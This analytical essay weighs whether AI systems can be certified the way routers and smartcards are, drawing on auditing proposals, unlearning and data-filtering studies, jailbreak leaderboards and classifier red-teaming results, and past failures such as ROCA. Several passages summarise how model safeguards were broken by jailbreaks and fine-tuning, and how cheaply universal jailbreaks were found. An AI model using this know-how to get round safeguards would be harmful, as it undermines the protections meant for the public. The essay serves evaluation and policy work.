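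The travel company could show the certifier a list of the booking assistant's risks, the name of the person responsible for model updates and the minutes of a meeting about customers' complaints. The certifier would check that these records exist and that staff act on them, but would not have to test the assistant with malicious messages. The standard sets no maximum failure rate and does not list capabilities that a model must lack. ETSI likewise distinguishes management systems, which deal with the broad processes of development and governance, from its own continuous checks on the AI system itself.

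ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025) is more specific. It grew out of British government guidance, and ETSI's *A world first* (2026) calls it the first global standard to set minimum security requirements for AI across the whole life cycle. The standard has 13 principles, grouped into five phases.

| Phase | Principles | Examples of what developers or operators have to show |
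| --- | --- | --- |
| Design | 1. Awareness of threats; 2. Secure design; 3. Threat and risk management; 4. Human responsibility | Security training suited to each job; an analysis of AI-specific attacks; no more permissions than the system needs |
| Development | 5. Protection of assets; 6. Secure infrastructure; 7. Secure supply chain; 8. Documentation; 9. Testing | An inventory of assets; separate environments for development; records of where public training data came from; security tests before release |
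| Deployment | 10. Communication with users | Guidance on appropriate use, limitations and likely failures |
| Maintenance | 11. Updates; 12. Monitoring | Patches, or a plan for systems that nobody can patch; logs of what users and the system do |
| End of life | 13. Disposal | Secure deletion of data and configuration details |

One provision requires developers to manage the security risks of models with "superfluous functionalities", such as a model that handles images and sound in a system that uses only text. Almost everything a general-purpose model can do is superfluous in a booking assistant, so the provision addresses part of the sceptics' problem. But it lets developers choose the method, and it covers security risks, not fraudulent letters that a customer might ask the assistant to write.

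The standard is less strict about changes to a model. It requires developers to test every model they release as part of a security assessment, but it only recommends using independent testers and treating a major update as a new version that needs a new evaluation. An assessor could still reasonably demand a new test after an update, since the updated model is also a released model, but the developer could dispute how thorough the test has to be.

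A companion document, TS 104 216, is meant to settle questions like this by explaining how to evaluate systems against the standard. In January 2026, wired-gov described it as still in development. ETSI's May 2026 article mentions a guide for implementing the standard but not TS 104 216. Without an agreed assessment method, two assessors may accept quite different evidence for the same provision.

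### Auditing frontier developers

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a much deeper examination of the companies that develop the most capable models. Independent auditors would verify a company's claims about safety and security and compare its systems and practices with relevant standards. They would examine the whole company, including how well it protects its models' parameters, because a model can cause harm without being released.

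The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Their name resembles that of the Common Criteria's assurance levels, but a higher AAL makes the examination broader as well as deeper. At the lowest level, the auditors mainly assess one system, while at the third they can examine anything the company does.

| Level | Duration | Access | What auditors may still miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through its ordinary interface, with filters on or off; some internal documents | Abilities that are hard to elicit; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
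| AAL-2 | Months or longer | Some access to the model's internals; samples of training logs; records of incidents and decisions; staff interviews | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 | Several years | All models, training data and relevant decisions, with continuous monitoring | Very sophisticated deception; compromised hardware |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several teams | Entirely new methods of evasion |

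Brundage and colleagues estimate, with much uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year and were not yet feasible in January 2026. They recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI generally and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

The example conclusions show what the extra access provides. At AAL-1, an auditor might report that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor might report having reproduced the company's capability tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure. This finding is stronger because a company could have excellent written procedures and ignore them under commercial pressure. METR's review of Anthropic's risk report, which drew on examples withheld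 from the public, also supports the case for access.

The auditors would state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding would lapse automatically once an assumption no longer held. They would review slow-moving matters such as a company's safety culture periodically, hold extra reviews after major releases or serious incidents, and use automated tools to monitor fast-changing settings. This approach suits AI much better than a fixed expiry date, but it depends on the auditors learning about the changes, and at AAL-1 they have to rely largely on what the company tells them.

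To protect auditors' independence, the paper calls for them to disclose financial relationships and observe cooling-off periods when people move between auditors and AI companies. Standard terms of engagement would make it harder for a company to seek out a lenient auditor. From AAL-3 upwards, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit. Brundage and colleagues also want a body that audits the auditors and can withdraw their accreditation, modelled on the one that oversees financial auditors in the United States. These precautions are sensible, although nobody has tried them all together on an AI company. Several of the co-authors work for organisations, including METR, that assess AI systems and would presumably get more work if audits became common.

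### A sound process and an unsafe product

The main objection to all these schemes is that a developer can follow a good process and still release a dangerous model. Manufacturers can rely on process controls when they know which steps make a part sound, such as hardening the steel at a certain temperature. Nobody understands AI training that well. A developer who repeats the same documented steps with more computing power may produce a model that can break into networks. A good process would include a test for this ability, but then the evidence of safety is the test result, not the existence of the procedure.

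People may also read a process certificate as a product certificate. A customer who sees "certified to ISO/IEC 42001" on a chatbot's website could easily conclude that somebody has tested the chatbot. Product certificates, such as the one for Clavister's firewall software, are already easy to misread. Patel complains that they reduce everything a laboratory has learned to "one bit". With a management-system certificate, the laboratory may never have seen the product.

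Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for wrongly judging a whole company by one part of it. They worry mostly about product tests, where auditors might examine the best-behaved model and miss a riskier one in internal use, or test components that are safe separately but not together. A reader makes the reverse mistake by inferring that a particular model is safe because the company is well managed.

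Supporters of process certification can reply that the Common Criteria have always combined the two kinds of evidence. Depending on the assurance requirements, evaluators check how the vendor tracks versions, protects its development site and delivers the product. They also test the product itself. Each check covers a weakness in the other. Testing alone cannot show that customers receive the version that the laboratory tested, so the vendor has to identify that version uniquely. Patel reports that some vendors fail here because their documents give a version number but do not link it to the file they sent to the laboratory.

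In addition to their assurance levels, Windows 2000 and the Kyocera printers met a requirement on fixing flaws. The vendor has to show that it has procedures for tracking reported flaws, correcting them and telling users about the corrections. Evaluators can examine the procedures but not the future fixes, so buyers should read this part of the certificate as closer to a promise.

The reply is convincing for the version tested in the laboratory but less so for later versions. Under TS 9569, evaluators test the original product and rely on the vendor's process for the patched one. That is reasonable for a router, most of which stays the same after a patch. When an AI developer replaces a model, the assessment of the developer's process may still be valid, but the product tests are not, and somebody has to repeat them. The auditors also have to confirm that customers are using the model they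 tested, which at AAL-2 they would do by comparing statistical "signatures" of the tested model and the one in use.

Small changes are harder to deal with. According to Brundage and colleagues, switching on a new tool or relaxing a filter can materially alter how easily people misuse a system, even if the model stays the same. An assessor therefore can't decide from the size of a change whether it needs a new test. A developer could run an agreed set of tests automatically after every change and call in outside testers for new models and tools, but auditors would have to judge whether the automatic tests are good enough to catch the changes that matter.

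## Whether excluded uses can be made unavailable

Tests that run after every change are only useful if the developer has written down what the safeguards must achieve. Sceptics expect that an exclusion, such as the rule that customers use the booking assistant only for travel, will remain an untested assumption. Their opponents can point to safeguards that people have built, attacked and measured.

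The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (2025) explains how to turn a usage policy into a requirement. If a policy forbids users to carry out malicious cyberattacks with a model, for example, the requirement is that the safeguards must prevent users from being able to do so. The paper also advises developers to state which attackers they have in mind and any assumptions, much as a Security Target does.

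No laboratory can confirm that safeguards always prevent an excluded use, so a certifier would have to replace "prevent" with a limit that evaluators can measure. The limit depends on how the developer enforces the exclusion.

| Means | Where it acts | Possible requirement | Laboratory check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leaving material out of the training data | On what the model learns | After a stated amount of further training on the subject, the model scores no higher than a stated level | Fine-tune a copy and test it |
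| Refusal training | On how the model responds | No attack within a stated effort gets more than a stated share of forbidden requests answered | Attack the model with its filters off |
| Narrowing the model by further training | On which abilities remain | Outside its subject, the model scores no higher than a stated level | Give it unrelated and forbidden tasks |
| Filters on input and output | On text passing between user and model | The same limit on attacks, and a maximum share of harmless requests blocked | Attack the whole system, then run ordinary requests through it |
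| Limits on access | On who can send a request | Only people who pass stated checks can use the capability | Try to register with false details or use a closed account |

### Leaving material out of the training data

A capability is extremely hard to remove once a model has it, according to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026). Some developers therefore try to keep the model from acquiring it.

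In *DETER* (November 2026), Glarou and Jaggi tested a stronger version of this approach on models with up to about a billion parameters, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. They removed the most medical fifth of the training text. At regular intervals during training, they also adjusted the parameters to make the model worse at predicting some of the removed text. Then they acted as the attacker and fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted such papers as well as a model trained on the full text.

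The largest model with data filtering alone needed about 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) to catch up. The largest DETER model needed 2.09 million, about 20 times as many. For the smallest models, the difference was only threefold. DETER hardly affected performance on general text, but performance on biology, the closest subject that Glarou and Jaggi wanted to keep, fell somewhat more than with filtering alone.

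The factor of 20 is weaker protection than it sounds, because 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the roughly 20 billion the model was trained on. An attacker who has the missing material could easily supply that much.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, used larger models and a subject closer to the real concern. They filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training, and they saw no damage to unrelated abilities. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as safeguards added after training had withstood.

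Filtering alone failed after 100,000 tokens of fine-tuning in one paper and withstood 300 million in the other. Much of the difference probably comes from what the papers measured. Glarou and Jaggi looked at how well a model predicts medical papers, while O'Brien and colleagues tested whether it can answer questions about dangerous biology. To be useful to a buyer, a certificate of resistance to fine-tuning would therefore have to specify the subject, the amount of fine-tuning and the test.

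Filtering also limits a model's knowledge more than its ability to use information from elsewhere. The models in *Deep Ignorance* could still use dangerous information that came with the question, as it might from a search tool. A further safeguard blocked this, but no safeguard that O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied information. Filtering is also poorly suited to harms that need no special knowledge. A developer could not remove a model's ability to write a fraudulent letter without also removing its ability to write a persuasive honest one.

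### Narrowing a model to one subject

The travel company cannot choose its supplier's training data, but it might be able to narrow what a finished model can do. In *Exclusive Unlearning*, Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026) specified only what a model should keep, which in one case was medicine, and trained it to produce nearly random output on everything else. The program around the model replaces such output with a fixed refusal.

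The treatment was tested on four small models, with one to seven billion parameters, by attacking them with jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. Before the treatment, between 10% and 53% of the jailbreak attempts succeeded, depending on the model and the test set. Afterwards, at most 0.3% did. Scores on medical exams stayed about the same.

This is close to a short list of functions, which sceptics say a general-purpose model cannot have. The largest model's score on school mathematics problems fell from 71% to 0.4%, which would be a serious defect in a general assistant but an advantage in a booking assistant. However, the same model kept some ability outside its intended use, answering 48% of easy four-option science questions correctly, well above the 25% expected from guessing. The vendor could therefore claim a measured loss of other abilities, but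 not that the model does only medicine.

Ordinary specialisation can make excluded uses easier to reach. When Sasaki and colleagues fine-tuned the models on medical material without the unlearning step, most became easier to attack. On one test set, the attack success rate against a three-billion-parameter model rose from 18% to 60%. A vendor's claim that it has specially trained a model for travel is therefore no evidence that other uses are unavailable, and the training may have weakened the model's original refusals.

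The unlearning was also easy to undo. After further fine-tuning on 400 examples, attacks succeeded about 40% of the time, so the unlearning had suppressed the harmful abilities without erasing them. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) found similar hidden abilities even in models trained to match the behaviour of one that had never learned the material. Training a new model to imitate the narrowed one removed them much more reliably, but it requires a second round of training. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) adds that nobody can see clearly how a model stored the unwanted material, which complicates "the certification of unlearning effectiveness". For now, a laboratory could certify a narrowed model only for a configuration in which users cannot train it further.

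### Refusal training and filters

Most developers rely on refusals and filters, and evaluators often attack both together. They worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work on most forbidden requests in a subject.

In July 2026, the research nonprofit FAR.AI ran the same attacks on four leading models. The attacks were 1,000 random combinations of known techniques and 500 combinations that experts had put together (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). The forbidden requests covered five areas: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological or nuclear weapons, explosive weapons, and cyberattacks. A jailbreak counted as universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the requests in at least one area.

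| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |

FAR.AI proposes this test as a minimum standard. A model that fails lacks defences that its competitors already use, but *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) warns that a pass is "not a certificate of safety". If the 1,000 combinations were a fair sample and none was a universal jailbreak, up to about 0.3% of all possible combinations could still work. The toolkit can produce more than 100 million combinations, so some 300,000 of them might work.

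The test also leaves out attacks that adapt to a model's responses. GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, also passed, although The Decoder reports that AISI's experts had developed a universal jailbreak against its cyber safeguards in six hours. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, so FAR.AI may have tested a stronger version, though AISI could not verify the final configuration.

A fixed set of attacks would suit exact conformance, which requires the same tests for every product. But the test steps in a profile are published, and a developer could block published attacks one by one without making the model harder to attack in other ways. A scheme would probably have to withhold some attacks, as FAR.AI did, and vendors could then no longer rehearse the whole evaluation.

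Anthropic has published figures for protection, refusals and added computation together. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes its original filters, which checked inputs and outputs separately and were trained on artificial examples based on a written list of permitted and forbidden content. They refused 0.38% of ordinary traffic and increased computation by 23%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares its own version of that design with three successors. The final system reads signals from inside the model during every conversation, which adds almost no computation, and sends only the 5.5% of conversations flagged as suspicious to a separate filter.

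| System | Attack attempts | Serious flaws found | Ordinary queries refused | Computing cost (separate filters = 100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate input and output filters | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One filter that sees question and answer | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cheap filter followed by a better one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

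Testers tried to get the system to answer eight forbidden questions about weapons of mass destruction. A flaw counted as serious if it let them get answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. They spent about 1,736 hours attacking the final system, and the one serious flaw took 30 hours to find. Nobody found an attack that worked on all eight questions.

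The cost clearly fell, but the gain in protection is less certain. Even if the final system had been no stronger than the first, testers would have had roughly a 15% chance of finding so few flaws in 198,000 attempts. The result also depends on who attacks. The paid testers found no attack that made the third system in the table answer all eight questions. Experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, but they needed considerable effort and automated tools.

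A refusal rate of 0.05%, or one query in 2,000, is an average over all traffic, most of which has nothing to do with weapons. Some of those refusals were presumably justified, but the rate for a working virologist could be far higher. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* therefore asks developers to report false alarms on harmless prompts and to break down results by type of biological risk. Scale AI publishes two scores for each model, one for harmful answers and one for refusing harmless requests. A certifier would need to set limits on both kinds of error, since a model that refused everything would meet any requirement about attacks.

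Refusal training also needs careful testing. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* proposes a "Resilience Gap", which measures how much less safely a model behaves under attack than normally. A laboratory could use it to compare models, but a model that answers forbidden requests without any attack would also have a small gap, so the laboratory would have to report each model's normal safety score as well.

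The AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, shows how quickly protection can improve. For two models released six months apart, the time an expert needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse rose from 10 minutes to more than seven hours. AISI had still broken the safeguards of every system it had tested. More capable models were not noticeably harder to break, and the strength of the safeguards depended mostly on how much work the developer had put into them.

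The improvement was also uneven. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that AISI needed five hours to find a jailbreak for biological misuse but only 10 minutes for other harmful content. A laboratory therefore could not infer from good results on biological weapons that a model also refuses to help with fraud. Such measurements can also become outdated quickly. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so a task that once took an expert many hours may now take much less human effort.

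### Limits on who gets access

A developer can also keep a capability away from most people. Anthropic was still restricting Claude Mythos to a small group when GPT-5.5 was already available to the public, according to The Decoder. GovAI recommends special access for vetted researchers, with extra oversight if the developer relaxes the model's restrictions for them. It also recommends assessing each major deployment separately, because one model may have different safeguards on different platforms.

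Access limits fit the Common Criteria better than the other means, because the standard's catalogue already has requirements for identifying users and controlling what they may do. Evaluators can try to log in as a vetted researcher or reach the unrestricted version from an ordinary account, but they have to assume that vetted researchers are honest, because they cannot test it. That assumption is more reasonable for a few hundred identified people than for the whole public.

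### When the developer publishes the parameters

Once a developer has published a model's parameters, the developer can no longer filter the use of downloaded copies or stop it by closing accounts. According to AISI, users can also cheaply remove the model's refusals, and the developer cannot patch the downloaded copies. Davies estimates that open models are about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

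Leaving material out of the training data is the only one of the five means that still offers much protection after a model is published, and tests of it have been modest. Each fine-tuning attack in *Deep Ignorance* took about 17 hours on two high-end processors. A criminal group could pay for much more computing than that, and the paper reports no results for attacks on that scale. The certificate for an open model could therefore state that the model withstood the amount of fine-tuning tested, but not that its users cannot acquire the capability.

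Open models also limit what a certificate for a closed model can achieve. According to AISI, open models now trail closed ones on cyber tasks by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Good safeguards on a leading service may delay a harmful use long enough for defenders to prepare, but they do not keep it unavailable for the five years that a certificate can last.

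### What a certificate could say

These results could support certifying a narrow claim about a particular version of a service. For example, a certificate could state that three experts with public information attacked the service for 200 hours and found no method that got more than a tenth of 50 listed requests answered, while the filters blocked fewer than 1% of harmless security questions. The results do not support certifying that a system cannot be used for cyberattacks. The sceptics are wrong that exclusions must remain assumptions, because resistance to misuse can be tested, but they are right that such tests do not show misuse is impossible.

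People certifying the protections around a model could include a filter, but it would do badly under the present rules. In the CEM's scoring of attack potential, a six-hour attack by an expert with public information and standard equipment scores 6 points, and the 30-hour attack on Anthropic's final system would score about 7. The lowest level of vulnerability analysis requires 10. To reach that score, the attack would have to take an expert more than two weeks, unless the developer could show that it closes attackers' accounts quickly enough to make the attack harder. Vendors will therefore prefer to leave harmful text out of the Security Target and certify only the gateway.

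A vendor of an application with an intended purpose can usefully claim to have made other uses measurably harder. The travel company could report how badly a narrowed model performs outside travel, or replace the text box with a form. A shared minimum such as FAR.AI's would also help authorities decide whether a provider has taken adequate measures, as the EU's ban on sexual deepfakes requires. Someone would first have to write a version for images.

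Filtering brings supporters of capability-based evaluation closer to their argument from inability. If a filtered model still fails after evaluators have fine-tuned it, they can certify that it lacked the knowledge even after that much fine-tuning. If the model has the capability, evaluators have to estimate how much risk remains with the safeguards in place. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* (2025) describes a way to do this. Evaluators measure how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards, then use a model of attackers' behaviour to estimate how much misuse the extra effort would prevent. Laboratories can measure the effort fairly well, but estimates of how many attackers would give up depend heavily on judgement.

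Because new jailbreaks keep appearing, the developer's processes also matter. In the same example, the developer tests its safeguards continuously or pays people who report jailbreaks, and it strengthens the safeguards or changes the deployment if the estimated risk becomes too high. A certifier could require the developer to block any reported universal jailbreak within a fixed number of days. The laboratory could check this by reporting a new one and timing the response.

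## Whether certified products have proved more secure

By December 2025, the AI Security Institute had broken the safeguards of every AI system it had tested. But researchers have also broken certified chips and payment terminals, so it is fairer to compare AI certification with what certification has achieved for such narrow products than with perfect security.

### Certificates and known flaws

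In *sec-certs* (2023), Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues at Masaryk University in Brno, who run the sec-certs list, compared 5,356 certificates with the National Vulnerability Database, a public American list of known flaws. About 30% of the certificates were still active. The database links each flaw to records of the products and versions it affects. The team's software matched a certificate to a record if the vendor was the same, the version numbers agreed and the product names were similar enough. Two of the researchers checked the matches for 100 certificates by hand and found 89% correct.

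The team found known flaws for 362 certificates, or about 7%, but this figure is hard to interpret. The software could match only 684 certificates to any record. More than half of those had a flaw, although products with reported flaws are probably more likely to have a record. Smartcard makers seldom report flaws to the database, so the team left smartcards out of the rest of the analysis. The team also counted flaws in parts of a product outside the evaluation boundary, which the laboratory did not have to examine.

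About 59% of the flaws became public after the certification date. Vendors may have fixed many of the others before the laboratory finished, but the published documents seldom show whether they did. The most common kinds of flaw, such as buffer overflows (a program writes more data than its reserved memory can hold) and failures to check input, were much the same as in open-source software.

The team also examined whether products that had undergone stricter evaluation had fewer or less severe flaws during their certificates' lifetimes. It used a rank correlation, which is −1 if stricter evaluation always goes with fewer or less severe flaws, 0 if there is no consistent relationship, and 1 if stricter evaluation always goes with more numerous or more severe flaws.

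| Evaluation requirement | Correlation with number of flaws | Correlation with average severity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overall assurance level | −0.02 | −0.28 |
| Vulnerability analysis | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| Test coverage | −0.03 | −0.33 |
| Independent testing | −0.05 | −0.29 |
| Procedures for fixing flaws | 0.06 | 0.14 |

Products with higher assurance levels had almost as many flaws as those with lower levels, but the flaws were somewhat less severe. Janovsky and colleagues call the relationship with severity strong, which seems overstated, since a correlation of −0.28 accounts for only about 8% of the variation in the severity rankings. The slightly positive correlations for flaw-fixing procedures may arise just because vendors with good procedures publish more of their flaws.

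A more serious limitation is that the team compared certified products only with one another. High assurance levels are more common for some kinds of product than for others, so products at different levels may differ for reasons unrelated to evaluation. Finding out whether certification makes products more secure would require comparing certified products with similar uncertified ones. The group later measured how certified products depend on one another, which does not answer this question.

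### ROCA: a flaw in certified chips

In October 2017, researchers from the same university announced a flaw, now known as ROCA, in a software library for chips from the German company Infineon. Some of the affected products had Common Criteria certificates at EAL5 with additions. The flaw affected RSA keys, which people use to encrypt data and sign documents. An RSA public key contains the product of two large secret primes, and anyone who recovers the primes can read the owner's messages and forge their signature.

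Finding large random primes is slow on a smartcard, so Infineon used a shortcut called Fast Prime. According to Infineon's *Background Information on software update of RSA key generation function*, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security certified Fast Prime as part of a software library, and nobody found a mathematical weakness during certification.

Nemec, Sys and colleagues, in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, worked without access to the code. They studied large numbers of keys that the chips had generated, and noticed that the primes left uneven patterns of remainders when divided by small numbers. Eventually they worked out that every prime had the form

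*p* = *k* × *M* + (65537ᵃ mod *M*)

Here *M* is a known constant, the product of the first 39 or more primes, and "mod *M*" means the remainder after dividing by *M*. Only *k* and the exponent *a* vary between keys of the same length. Each prime in a 512-bit key is 256 bits long but has only 99 bits of randomness, 37 from *k* and 62 from *a*.

An attacker who guesses *a* correctly knows the remainder when *p* is divided by *M*. If that remainder gives information equivalent to about half of *p*'s bits, a method devised by Don Coppersmith can calculate the rest. With the full *M*, there are too many values of *a* to try, but *M* is much larger than the method needs. The team therefore replaced it with one of its divisors, which still gave enough information and left far fewer values to try. Breaking a 2048-bit key then took about 50 processor-years on average, which Infineon equates to a month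 on 600 processors.

The random number generator worked properly, and Fast Prime did produce primes, but Fast Prime lost more than half the randomness in the process. Evaluators could therefore have checked the source of randomness and the finished primes separately and found nothing wrong. To find the flaw, they would have had to check whether the primes were as varied as random ones. Once the pattern is known, software can recognise an affected key in microseconds. Patel notes that the evaluators of these chips had claimed resistance to attackers with high attack potential. The library had contained the flaw since 2012 at the latest, so about five years passed before anyone showed publicly that the claim was wrong.

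Nemec and colleagues also criticise certification for rewarding secrecy. Because the CEM gives an attack more points if it needs confidential information, a product can pass more easily if its vendor keeps the design secret. Secrecy probably delayed the discovery of Infineon's flaw, but it did not protect the company's customers, because the attack needs only a public key.

Many products used the same library. In a sample of 130,152 Estonian citizens with ID cards, 55% had an affected key. A memo to EU governments in June 2017 listed two affected smartcard products, but Estonia's card used a different certified chip with the same library. According to Janovsky and colleagues, the Estonian government did not learn of the problem until September.

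*Chain of trust* (Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2024) later traced how often certified products rely on one another. Smartcards account for about a third of all certificates, and 62% of them reuse another certified component. In November 2023, 23% of valid smartcards relied on the ten most widely reused components. The team also examined 15 groups of connected products and estimated that a critical flaw in a group's most widely used component could affect about 70% of the group. Matyas and Svenda (2026) report in *sec-certs* that the share of active smartcards using the top ten had fallen to 16% by March 2026. They conclude that ROCA, which affected more than 50 certified products, was not an outlier. Reuse is still sensible because a laboratory can examine one shared component more thoroughly than fifty separate ones, but a mistake in that evaluation affects far more people.

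### A payment terminal and a paperclip

In February 2008, Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson at Cambridge described an attack on certified payment terminals that was much simpler than ROCA, which required advanced mathematics. Their paper, *Thinking Inside the Box*, examined the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme, two widely used devices into which customers insert a card and type their PIN. Both had mechanisms to detect tampering.

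The card sends its details to the terminal, and the terminal sends the PIN to the card for checking. Neither message was encrypted, according to the researchers' University of Cambridge web page, so a thief who tapped the line between card and terminal could record both. On the Ingenico device, the researchers reached this line through an opening that lets users change a SIM card. ITPro's *Chip and PIN terminals hacked* quotes their conclusion that an attack that should have cost $25,000 took only a bent paperclip, a needle, some wire and a little imagination. With practice, they could attach the tap in minutes.

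The tamper detection could work as designed and still fail to protect the PIN, because an attacker could reach the line without triggering it. Evaluators who tested each protection separately could easily miss this. Patel thinks nobody had considered such a cheap attack. Drimer and colleagues blame the certification process as well as the design, though the Common Criteria are not solely responsible, since payment terminals go through several evaluation and certification procedures.

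### Who chooses and pays the laboratory

One explanation for such failures is that the vendor chooses and pays the laboratory. Patel attributes this argument to Anderson and Fuloria (2009) and to *How Certification Systems Fail* (Murdoch, Bond and Anderson, 2012). Vendors want certificates quickly and cheaply, but a thorough laboratory takes longer and is more likely to find a problem that delays sales. Because thorough and lenient laboratories issue the same certificate, buyers cannot tell which products passed a harder examination and won't pay extra for them. The thorough laboratory then loses business unless it lowers its standards. Economists call this a market for lemons, after the used-car trade, where sellers of good cars leave the market because buyers cannot recognise good cars and won't pay more for them.

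The people who suffer from a careless evaluation may have no influence over it. Murdoch and colleagues trace most of the banking industry's security certification standards to the Ware Report, a 1970 task force report for the US Department of Defense on protecting classified information. A department protecting its own secrets has good reason to want a thorough evaluation. The maker of a payment terminal has less reason, because the bank customers whose PINs are at risk choose neither the terminal nor the laboratory that evaluates it. *How Certification Systems Fail*, the researchers' summary on Light Blue Touchpaper, argues that the failure to follow the Ware Report's recommendations can explain why flaws in certified banking systems went undetected for so long.

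The incentive exists, but its effect is hard to measure, and none of these researchers compared laboratories paid by vendors with laboratories paid by someone else. There is better evidence that vendors use their control over the scope of certification. Janovsky and colleagues found cases where a vendor responded to a newly discovered flaw by narrowing the certified scope instead of fixing the product. They also describe a certified network camera whose evaluation assumed that its network connection was secure. The incentive explains ROCA less well, since an honest, well-funded laboratory could also have failed to anticipate the mathematical attack.

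### What evaluation gets right

Defenders of certification can point out that certification bodies oversee the laboratories and can act when a flaw appears later. Infineon developed its fix for the ROCA flaw with the German certification body and submitted the new version for certification. After researchers found another flaw in Infineon's cryptography, heise online's *EUCLEAK* reported three new German certificates for security chips with updated software. The certification body was still examining other products with Infineon chips at the time.

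Some schemes, however, supervise more strictly than others. When a product combines several certified layers, Germany and the Netherlands require a new evaluation for the oldest certificate every 18 months. Janovsky and colleagues found that 23% of German smartcard certificates for such products appeared to break this rule, compared with 1% of Dutch ones, though some re-evaluations may not have been published.

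Counts of disclosed flaws also leave out those that vendors fix before certification. Patel describes evaluators finding devices that accept a deliberately broken chain of digital certificates, which could let an impostor pass as a trusted server. He also thinks that evaluators reliably catch simple flaws and known flaws in bundled components, provided the vendor lists those components honestly. These early fixes are probably the strongest argument for evaluation, but laboratories do not publish how many flaws they catch, so outsiders cannot tell how large the benefit is.

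The published documents also help outsiders investigate flaws. For example, researchers found that attackers could recover secret keys from an Athena smartcard by measuring how long it took to sign messages. They traced the problem to a separately certified library, whose Security Target described both secure functions and faster ones with less protection. The card had probably used the faster ones by mistake. Janovsky and colleagues then used the sec-certs tools to find 32 other certificates that referred to the library and might be affected. The published documents do not let outsiders repeat the laboratory's tests, because the detailed results are confidential.

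### Which weaknesses AI certification would inherit

Many of these weaknesses do not depend on the kind of product. A developer that may choose and pay its own examiner has a reason to pick a lenient one, whether the certificate covers a gateway, an application, a model or the developer's processes. Some proposals for AI auditors would change who pays, but certification of routers and smartcards needs that reform just as much. Examiners will also miss attacks that nobody has thought of, and developers will be tempted to leave the difficult parts out of scope.

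AI products also share components. The travel company's booking assistant and its recruitment tool run on the same model, which other companies may use as well, so one jailbreak could work against many certified products, even if each had a single, narrow purpose. Certifiers could reduce this problem by publishing which model version and safeguards each product uses, so that a government in Estonia's position could quickly find out whether it was affected. A developer that runs its own model can repair it for all its customers at once, which is an advantage over Infineon, whose library was often in read-only memory that nobody could update.

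Failures are also harder to identify and fix in a general-purpose model. ROCA broke a clear requirement, that nobody should be able to work out a secret key from the public one. Once researchers had done so, nobody could dispute that the product had failed. Software could identify the affected keys, and Infineon could replace the method that generated them. With a general-purpose model, people may disagree about whether an answer is harmful. Even if they agree, they have no quick test that finds every other request with the same effect, and retraining the model to refuse one kind of request may change its answers to others.

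A gateway with fixed rules avoids most of these extra difficulties. The record of narrow products suggests that testing such a gateway would catch known flaws and false claims fairly well, but would be less dependable against new kinds of attack. Testing the model's own behaviour would have the same weaknesses, and evaluators would also lack a complete list of what to test.
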